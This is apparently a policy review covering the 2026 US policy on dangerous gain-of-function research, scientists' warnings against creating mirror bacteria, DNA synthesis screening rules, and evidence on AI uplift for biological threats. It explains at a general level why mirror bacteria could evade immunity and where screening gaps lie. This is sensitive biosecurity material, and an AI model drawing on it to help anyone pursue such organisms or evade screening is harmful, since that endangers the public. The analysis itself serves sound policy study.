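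The penalties are heavy enough to deter researchers despite those odds. The government can withdraw current funding and bar a researcher or institution from federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant terms must also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, which could expose an institution to a false-claims lawsuit. The penalties can apply to researchers who fail to recognise that their work has become dangerous, as well as to those who lie. A cautious virologist therefore has good reason to report borderline projects or choose a different subject.

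### Is it a ban?

The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. In it, the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop such work nationwide. Privately funded laboratories can continue, but the government strongly encourages them to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of receiving federal money later. Universities that receive federal life-science funding must also report any DGOF research they conduct with other money.

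The policy begins by stating that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote makes the prohibition less absolute. According to the footnote, some research will contribute to vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, and reviewers should weigh that possible benefit against the possible harm. The footnote is attached to the definition of DGOF research, so a reviewer might conclude that a project with large enough medical benefits falls outside the prohibited category. A stricter reviewer could treat the footnote as advice for borderline cases only. The policy does not specify which reading is correct.

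Urgent projects can receive a faster review, completed within 30 days. Agency heads can request one after consulting the director of OSTP and the national security adviser. The expected benefits must exceed the risks, and the research must be either critical to national security or necessary to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency. Nickels had described a dispute about whether agencies could bypass the process for security reasons. The policy as written allows them a faster review but no exemption.

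Political appointees and experts therefore share the decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether DGOF research can receive federal money | The president and OSTP |
| Which outcomes and harms count | OSTP |
| Which foreign institutions and people are off limits | The intelligence director and the secretaries of state, agriculture and health |
| Whether to request a faster review | Agency heads, after consulting two White House officials |
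| Whether a proposal might produce one of the seven outcomes | The researcher and her institution's committee, with checks by the funding agency |
| Whether the project is in the prohibited category | The federal review body recommends and the funding agency decides |

Members of the public have little formal role. The federal review body is to consist of officials and subject experts, and the policy does not mention lay members. A U.S. government web page calls the body "public-facing", which seems to refer to its annual public report. Residents may have more influence on ordinary laboratory safety. In a separate draft policy that August, NIH (2026) proposed to extend its safety guidelines to all biological hazards and strengthen institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), after six regional listening sessions open to the public.

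### What GAO found about benefits and secrecy

Members of Congress had asked GAO to find out what this research had achieved and how the health department reviewed its risks. GAO completed its study in January 2026, six months before the new policy. It searched for literature published between 2019 and 2024 and found only 11 relevant sources, including seven commentaries and two research articles. It added seven policy reports and interviewed eight experts, four of whom had written some of the literature.

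Seven of the eight experts agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped with vaccines and treatments. One supporter said that researchers had used such methods to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells and test whether a vaccine worked. An opponent answered that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, not ones created in a laboratory.

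Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Some of GAO's sources counted contributions to general knowledge that vaccine developers later used, while others counted only experiments that led directly to a product. Both sides can therefore cite the same history, but neither has strong evidence because there are few original studies. The administration had little data when it stated that the risks clearly outweigh the benefits in some cases, as did NIH when it made the opposite judgement and funded the work.

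GAO criticised the health department for keeping its risk reports from the public, including one its agencies sent to the White House in December 2024. NIH told GAO that it had supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by the dual-use rules. Food and Drug Administration officials said they kept such information private because nobody required them to release it. Officials at two other agencies supported publishing general figures.

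The department did publish summaries of its reviews of enhanced pandemic pathogens. By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects for that review. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. This record counts against Britschgi's claim that the panel let almost every project proceed without modification, but it doesn't rebut the more serious complaint that NIH referred too few projects.

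GAO recommended that the department publish the results of its risk reviews, the safety measures and the number of projects. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised openness once the new policy was in place. That policy requires the federal review body to report its recommendations publicly every year, without details that could threaten security or reveal business secrets. This would meet part of GAO's request but would not cover higher-risk projects that never reach the review body.

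### The case for the ban and the objections

Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, argues that the prohibited work can endanger American lives and that even strong safeguards leave some risk. Opponents of the research add that its benefits are too small to justify any serious risk. If that is true, the government need not settle the dispute between Fouchier and his critics over how likely an escape is, because even a very small chance of a pandemic would outweigh the benefits.

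The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson makes this case in *The Fauci factor*, for the campaign group Biosafety Now. He complains that NIH's leaders claimed in 2011 and 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks, although nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis. He also argues that the H5N1 experiments could not predict the next pandemic, which a coronavirus caused. But other laboratory work had given some warning of a coronavirus pandemic. GAO describes studies from 2013 and 2015 showing that certain bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. These studies are weak support for gain-of-function research, because the 2013 study used a virus isolated from a bat and GAO classed only the 2015 study as gain-of-function research of concern.

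Defenders can point to bird flu as a current use of the results. H5N1 has spread to American dairy cattle, and by December 2025 officials had confirmed 41 human infections linked to dairy herds since 2024. Scientists are checking the virus for genetic changes that might help it spread between people, and two of GAO's sources valued the ferret experiments for identifying such changes. One policy report also found that some of the knowledge from gain-of-function work cannot be gained any other way. Critics think safer methods, such as using weakened viruses or parts of viruses, could often provide similar benefits.

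Funding may influence which of these methods scientists choose. Some virologists privately told The New Atlantis that leading journals can encourage scientists to experiment with real viruses instead of using computer simulations or other safer methods, because riskier research is more likely to be published. A rule at the funding stage would reduce that incentive before anyone has made a dangerous virus. David Relman, who sat on NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, has also argued for deciding at the earliest stage whether an experiment should happen.

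The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines its categories too broadly and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, calls for investment in safe facilities and training instead. The policy exempts developing essential medical products, and its test of societal harm should protect most routine work. But the microbiologists have some reason to worry, because in 2025 NIH used an equally broad definition to suspend low-risk studies of bacteria and fungi.

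Other health professionals doubt that the country needs another layer of review. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap the new committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table". Existing committees missed the Wuhan project, which partly answers her first question. On her second question, the policy requires agencies to set up the committee, name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but it does not explain who appoints them. In Cambridge in 1976, by contrast, the city manager publicly explained how he had chosen the residents' board.

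### Did scientists mistake a political question for a technical one?

The New Atlantis blames the virologists' defeat partly on how they argued. For a decade they debated risks and benefits with other experts, in journals and government meetings, as if better calculations could settle the matter. At a 2015 workshop, Fouchier rejected Lipsitch's estimates, saying he preferred "no numbers" to ridiculous ones. But the public had to decide how much danger it would accept for the sake of knowledge, and most people had never heard of the research. The essay argues that experts can inform this decision but not make it for everyone else, and that open political debate might have produced a lasting policy.

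Much of this is persuasive. Selgelid's example for NSABB had already shown that people could accept the same risk estimates and still disagree about whether to allow an experiment. Casadevall, Imperiale and a colleague argued in 2014 that scientific understanding was a benefit in itself and could justify more risk. That is a value judgment, and taxpayers who might catch an escaped virus are entitled to disagree.

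The New Atlantis accepts the common objection that citizens lack the expertise to judge virus research, but argues that science depends on public permission, especially when it endangers the public. This argument justifies giving citizens authority over the goals of research and the acceptable level of risk, but it does not help them recognise which experiments exceed that level. The trouble with the 40 suspended projects came from identifying such experiments, so the 2026 policy still depends on microbiologists.

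A better public debate probably would not have saved the earlier policies either. The pandemic killed an estimated 27 million people, and suspicion of the Wuhan laboratory would probably have damaged the field's reputation no matter how open virologists had been. The consultations of 2014 to 2016 reached few people outside the professions, but nobody can know whether reaching more would have changed what happened in 2025.

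The order was a political decision, but not the kind of public deliberation that the essay recommends. Bhattacharya presented it as the public's refusal to take the risk. Voters had elected Trump and could hold him responsible for the result in a way that they could not hold a journal editor responsible. But they had elected him on many issues at once, and the election did not show how much risk they would accept for a better vaccine. The new policy therefore has clearer democratic authority than the old expert system, but it is based on little more evidence of what the public thinks about this research.

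### Congress and the 2026 deadlines

A president can replace a predecessor's policy, as Trump did with the 2024 rules, but Congress could make the system more durable by passing a law. The Risky Research Review Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2025 alongside a similar House bill, would create a life sciences research security board within the executive branch. According to GAO, the bills would have an independent board review and approve federal funding for high-risk research. The board would have more power than the 2026 review body, which only makes recommendations to funding agencies. Another Senate bill, from February 2025, would go further and deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research.

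Supporters of an independent board think agencies should not have the final say over projects they want to fund. A law would also let elected legislators debate the rules in public. But Congress would find it harder to correct a bad definition once it was in a statute, and the research changes quickly. The 2026 policy requires OSTP to review its rules at least every four years.

The administration has not yet shown that its system works. If the deadlines run from 20 July 2026, agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's release on 28 July, which makes the deadlines 26 October and 25 November. Elsewhere, the policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance.

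It was unclear in late November 2026 whether agencies had met either of the earlier deadlines, since no announcement of the body or the guidance had been found. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy in a 17 November newsletter without mentioning either. Agencies may have made progress without publicising it.

Because of the delay, the 2025 suspension remains in force. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that projects flagged as potential DGOF research stay paused until both the guidance and the review body are ready. Some of these projects may qualify for funding under the new rules, but scientists cannot resume them until the body can review them.

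## Mirror life: scientists warn against their own research

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known living things. Several of them had hoped to create it themselves. Their warning came at least a decade before anyone was likely to be able to make such an organism, whereas governments had reviewed the bird flu experiments only after the viruses existed.

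### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, and turning one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this chirality, or handedness. Living things mostly use one form of each molecule. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the amino acids in proteins are almost all left-handed, while sugars are right-handed. Molecules in the body interact according to their shape, so they often fail to act on a reversed one. People can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it, as academics at the National University of Singapore note in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

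In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Evolution could not turn an ordinary bacterium into one, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to flip at once. A mirror bacterium alone in a flask with suitable nutrients would grow much like an ordinary one, but its contact with other life would be dangerous.

Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain why immune systems might fail against mirror bacteria. The body's first defences detect bacteria with receptors that fit common bacterial molecules, and the mirror versions probably wouldn't fit. Later defences, such as antibodies, can in principle recognise almost any shape. But they usually need a signal from the first defences, and immune cells must also cut up a bacterium's proteins and display the pieces, which is harder with mirror proteins because they resist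 cutting. In two genetic disorders that each impair one part of this system from birth, at least 40 per cent of patients die despite aggressive treatment.

Mirror bacteria might also escape the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria. The most common killers of bacteria are viruses called phages, which could not reproduce in a mirror cell because the cell could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but be unable to digest them.

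Mirror bacteria would grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, and they would have to live mainly on simpler nutrients that have none. Even so, a population can spread while growing slowly if few of its members die. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day and their natural enemies kill the entire increase. A mirror strain that added only 20 per cent a day and lost 5 per cent would still double about every five days.

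### The December 2024 warning

Mirror life once seemed harmless. George Church, the Harvard geneticist who remembered the Cambridge debate of 1976, promoted it in a book with Ed Regis. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes their idea of a separate biology that would not affect other life. According to the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world*, when *WIRED* asked Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he first replied that they could not infect us.

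In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate, according to Stephen Ornes's magazine article *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Ornes also reports that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, suggested looking into the risks of mirror life. Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt at MIT that year to work on this and other biosecurity questions.

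The warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Its signatories included synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and security specialists from nine countries, including China, India and Brazil. Church signed, as did Thomas Inglesby and David Relman, who had criticised the handling of the bird flu research. Two signatories writing in Think Global Health counted two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies in the group.

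Most of the signatories had doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. They came to believe that they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Laboratories could make the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it. They made three main requests:

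- Nobody should permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should declare that they will not pay for it.
- Authorities should prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.
- They should consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, and passing new laws.

The signatories said they would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules used in drugs and research, and thought most work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

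The scientists who warned against mirror life judged the ability to make it to be "likely at least a decade away". *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggested that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time. Work on ordinary, non-mirror synthetic cells has since advanced. In 2026, University of Minnesota researchers reported building a cell-like system from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations, but it was not alive.

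### Who is bound by the responses

Scientists and officials discussed the warning at several meetings in 2025, including in Paris, in Manchester and at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Cuéllar and colleagues report that hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and policymakers supported the call for safeguards.

This support is not fully independent of the scientists who issued the warning. They had set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion, and its deputy director organised a series of the international meetings, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*. The fund also helped pay for a meeting of more than 125 people at two American universities' invitation. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that participants discussed how governance could develop alongside the science, rather than whether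 the work should ever happen.

Germany's biosafety commission provided better evidence when it independently reviewed the scientists' analysis and supported its main findings. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that the commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025.

International bodies then issued their own warnings. The WHO warned in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

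The July 2026 American policy has more force, because a footnote counts the "creation of mirror organisms" among the outcomes that federal money cannot support. But the footnote does not mention mirror genomes or other components. Research on a component could still fall under the policy if it aimed to produce a whole organism, or if experts saw a non-trivial chance that it would. While mirror life remains a decade away, a grant to study a single component would probably fall outside the policy.

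| Step | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| *Science* article, December 2024 | Nobody, though its signatories have taken a public position |
| German biosafety commission's endorsement | Nobody |
| WHO's questions and answers | Nobody |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief | Nobody |
| UNESCO committee's call for a moratorium | Nobody |
| American policy, July 2026 | Researchers and institutions that receive federal life-science money, and the agencies that fund them |

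No global ban exists, and a privately funded laboratory could still try to make a mirror bacterium. Cuéllar and colleagues urged public and private funders to promise not to support such work. They warned that researchers could find another funder unless the largest ones joined. In autumn 2026 the Singapore academics were still suggesting that their country's funders could announce such a promise.

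*Mirror Life* (2026), by the American research institute RAND, argues that prevention is the only reliable defence because containment would be impossible once the knowledge spread. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND recommends that the United States work with China first, through open scientific collaboration and shared risk assessments. RAND rejects an allies-only approach because it could start the competition it was meant to avoid.

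### Doubts about the size of the risk

In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser held a roundtable with 11 experts, who were less certain than the signatories. The UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records some consensus that mirror organisms were "at least decades away". Participants thought that making one would be extremely difficult, if possible at all. They pointed out that a mirror bacterium's handedness might help it evade immune cells but might also leave it unable to invade the body's cells, and that nobody knew which effect would matter more. They also said that some existing antibiotics could treat an infection.

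Cooper and Sweere answer that a mirror bacterium would not need special tools to invade the body. Ordinary bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a mirror bacterium could do harm simply by multiplying once inside. Antibiotics also rely on the immune system to clear an infection, and people with severely weakened immunity can die despite effective drugs.

But Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that some immune defences do not depend on handedness. These could partly compensate for those that fail if the body's defences work side by side, but if they work in sequence, one failure could disable the rest. Neither author is neutral, since Cooper signed the 2024 warning and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.

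The only direct test of the danger would be to create a mirror bacterium, which is what the signatories want to prevent. Physicists could defend colliders by pointing to similar collisions in nature, but no mirror bacteria are known in nature. Researchers can still gather indirect evidence, for example by growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, the reverse of what a mirror bacterium would face in the wild.

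The British roundtable supported guidelines to prevent the creation of replicating mirror organisms, and two of its participants, Gregory Winter and Patrick Yizhi Cai, had signed the *Science* article. The group disagreed with the signatories more about the timing and size of the danger than about what to do.

Experts also disagree somewhat about the benefits of mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues argue that scientists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The British experts noted that chemists could not yet make some promising ones at scale, which was a key reason to want a mirror organism. WHO expects better chemical methods to produce enough of these molecules. If WHO is right, a ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice few benefits, and even a small chance of disaster is enough to justify it.

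### Where to draw the line

Mirror molecules already have medical uses. The drug etelcalcetide, which treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The body breaks mirror molecules down slowly, so drugs made from them can last longer.

Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but call the warning "strong but incomplete" because it gave little guidance on which earlier steps to allow. They worry that banning only the final step would let researchers continue until making a mirror bacterium was almost trivial, while banning anything that might contribute could stifle much of biochemistry. Two of the five authors, the synthetic biologists Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the warning.

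They propose barriers at which research would stop while scientists and the public reassessed it. A good barrier has to be clear and has to matter morally. The line between editing genes in a patient and editing genes that children will inherit has lasted for 50 years because anyone can understand it. A rule that allowed gene editing only for "serious" disease would be weaker, since people disagree about whether deafness counts. For mirror life, they suggest five candidates:

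| Step that researchers would not take | Argument for stopping there | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Making an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Stops work on a mirror one very early | Also blocks useful research unrelated to mirror life |
| Making a mirror ribosome | Easy to recognise, and no mirror cell could live without one | Gives up a possible way to make mirror drugs |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall | Easy to recognise, and no cell exists without an enclosure | Very close to a living cell |
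| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce | Clear to scientists and the public | Scientists would have little reason to do the work leading up to it |
| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce outside the laboratory | Targets the main danger | Relies on safeguards that someone could remove |

Ribosomes make proteins in cells. Evans and colleagues suggest that making a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now, though they do not call for any particular line. WHO reports that some scientists already treat it as a red line. One laboratory has made parts of a mirror ribosome, so prohibiting it would affect research already under way.

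In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist replied that the proposal paid too little attention to people who want to cause a catastrophe. The scientist argued that such people cannot do the basic research themselves but could finish a project that legitimate laboratories had nearly completed. The scientist therefore wanted legitimate research to stop far enough short of completion to make this essentially impossible, even if that meant giving up some useful science.

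This is a good reason to stop well before creating a living mirror cell, but it does not show exactly where to stop. The mirror ribosome seems the best of the five candidates. Today's mirror drugs are made without one, so banning it would prevent possible future products but not current treatments. The British experts instead suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA, which would allow short strands for medicines but could hinder research on storing data in DNA. The Singapore academics favour closer scrutiny at each stage and report that scientists have not yet agreed on a red line.

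### Who noticed the danger

Specialists in mirror molecules, like the molecular biologists at Asilomar in 1975, were non-specialists on much of the risk. In another reply in Issues in Science and Technology, a University of Minnesota biologist recalls working excitedly on parts for a future mirror cell: "I was not equipped to consider the ecological or human health implications". The biologist changed course after others presented evidence of the dangers.

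Ethicists attended the 2019 workshop that recommended mirror bacteria, so having outsiders present was not enough. A funder willing to pay someone to look for dangers made the difference, along with experts in immunity and ecology who could assess them.

People outside biology had more influence on the debate about rules. Evans is a social ethicist, and his co-authors include a philosopher of science and a bioethicist. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, and his co-authors warn that scientists may want to protect their own lines of research, and say that policymakers must also hear from civil society, ethicists and industry.

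Ordinary citizens have played little visible part. Evans and colleagues think public values should guide policy in general terms while experts turn those values into specific rules, because most people have no time to learn the biology. They suggest inviting public deliberation at each barrier. The public could be asked, for example, to decide how to weigh the value of future mirror drugs against a wider margin of safety.

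### Did acting early make restraint easier?

Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror life with nuclear weapons. By the time governments began negotiating over atomic energy in 1946, the United States had already used the bomb, and other countries did not want to give up the chance to build one. Nobody has a mirror bacterium, and in October 2025 Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researchers trying to make one. According to RAND's 2026 strategy, however, some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell.

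Waiting to impose a ban could give companies time to invest in the later steps, and Evans and colleagues fear that research would then be hard to stop. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, one of the signatories, imagines a future drug company that promises to keep its mirror life safely contained and asks everyone to trust it.

The scientists' restraint has explanations besides timing. Mirror bacteria offer few benefits that other methods cannot provide, and the signatories could give up a distant ambition while continuing most of their current work. Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, had completed experiments and papers to defend. Restraint does not require early action, since the scientists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 had already begun their experiments. But acting early probably helps, as scientists broadly agree about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make,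 and disagree about the mirror ribosome that some of them are already trying to build.

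## DNA synthesis and AI-designed biology

Scientists can order a particular piece of DNA online from companies that make it out of simple chemicals. Most orders are for routine research, but someone could try to buy part of a dangerous pathogen, so many companies screen their orders. Screening was voluntary at first, but the American government now requires it for the researchers it funds. AI has made screening more important, because some AI models can design biological sequences and others may help untrained people with laboratory work.

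### How companies make and screen DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, which scientists write as the letters A, C, G and T. To order DNA, a customer sends a company the sequence of letters. The company builds short strands one nucleotide at a time, joins them into longer pieces and ships the result. Scientists can assemble these pieces into genes, and even into the complete genomes of viruses and bacteria. Some laboratories now own a benchtop synthesizer, which lets them make DNA on site instead of ordering all of it from a supplier.

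To screen an order, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it, and uses software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that under the 2024 American rules, a sequence was "of concern" if it most closely matched an organism or toxin on the government's control lists. The rules made an exception if an identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism, since dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. A match does not prove bad intent, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a virus.

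Research has found gaps in screening, and screening companies wrote fixes for one gap before the study describing it appeared in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

### From a voluntary code to the 2026 policy

Leading DNA synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol because no official guidance covered their business, as The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts. The US government followed in 2010 with voluntary guidance, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

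In April 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, made screening of DNA orders a condition of federal life-science funding. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), funded researchers were to buy DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the government's screening framework, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, in an order on dangerous gain-of-function research, President Trump told OSTP to revise or replace the framework.

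The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that wants Congress to go further, describes the replacement's main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

- Anyone with federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
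- These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, and keep records for at least eight years.
- They must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has verified.
- Screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

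NIST will also test the screening systems and suppliers by posing as an adversary, whereas the 2024 framework largely relied on suppliers' own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027.

Biosecurity specialists gave the policy qualified support, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder but thought some of its key terms were vague. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new synthesizers. It encourages but does not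 require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines.

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that don't screen orders. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everybody, as Esvelt hopes. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can charge less than competitors that do. This is partly why large American synthesis companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market.

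### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or S. 3741, in January 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers to buyers in the United States. The rules would apply regardless of who funds the buyer or where the company is based. Violations could cost an individual up to $500,000 and an organisation up to $750,000.

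The bill is also meant to limit the burden on research. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities with a good record, and they would not have to check customers ordering clearly harmless products. The bill calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy.

Support for a law grew in the summer. On 3 June life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. It warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. According to Nextgov, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both are well placed to know what their models can do, but they also have an interest in rules that regulate DNA suppliers rather than AI companies. DNA companies have asked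 for these rules too, so the executives' interest doesn't make the proposal wrong.

A companion effort, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House in August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

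A weaker bill, H.R. 3029, has advanced further. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) shows that it moved from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026. The bill would support NIST's work on voluntary technical standards. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes it as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". Good standards would help with any later law, but they would not change the incentives of a supplier that prefers not to screen.

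### Britain and the European Union

The UK Government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is non-binding advice for both the companies that make DNA and the people who buy it. It aims to reduce misuse while supporting legitimate work. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty across the EU. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

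| Measure | Whom it binds | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American screening policy | People and institutions with federal life-science money, and suppliers that want their business | Published on 5 November; full force in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Every company selling synthetic DNA or synthesizers to buyers in the United States | Before Congress |
| H.R. 3029 | Nobody, since the standards would be voluntary | Through the House, not yet law |
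| British guidance | Nobody | Published |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers in the EU market | Proposed in December 2025 |

Differences between countries' rules matter because DNA is easy to post. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but it would have less effect on a company that sells only in its own country.

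### What AI adds to the risk

Chatbots and AI agents can explain published methods, plan experiments and troubleshoot, so they might help a beginner attempt work that specialists already do. Biological design tools are AI systems that produce DNA, RNA or protein sequences, and they might help a specialist make something new.

The best evidence about beginners comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people without laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about 4 of 77 people) completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about 5 of 76) in the internet group.

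The trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish the sequence. Because it assigned participants at random, it is stronger evidence than a test in which a model answers questions about biology. But so few participants succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Its results give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success rates that runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the AI group, so AI could have doubled a true success rate of 6 per cent without the trial detecting it. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and did not test trained biologists.

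One common explanation for such results is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at a laboratory bench and cannot easily learn from text. Bad advice was also a barrier in this trial. Researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and at RAND read the exchanges between participants and models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach someone to handle cells. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

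In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria and might lead to new treatments. The study shows that AI can help design a complete virus, but not that it can design one that spreads among people, which would have to enter human cells and withstand human immune defences.

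AI can also speed up testing. The Hindustan Times describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein and cut the cost of ingredients per gram of protein from $698 to $422 (about 40 per cent). People still had to keep the laboratory running. The project involved a harmless protein and a well-equipped company, so it is better evidence of the pace of legitimate research than of what a lone attacker could do.

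### Developers' biological thresholds

AI developers set their own thresholds for biological danger and add safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI began to treat a model as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice that much.

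Anthropic reported a more mixed judgement in June 2026 in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a published account of the models' abilities, tests and risks. It said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to cause harm, but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

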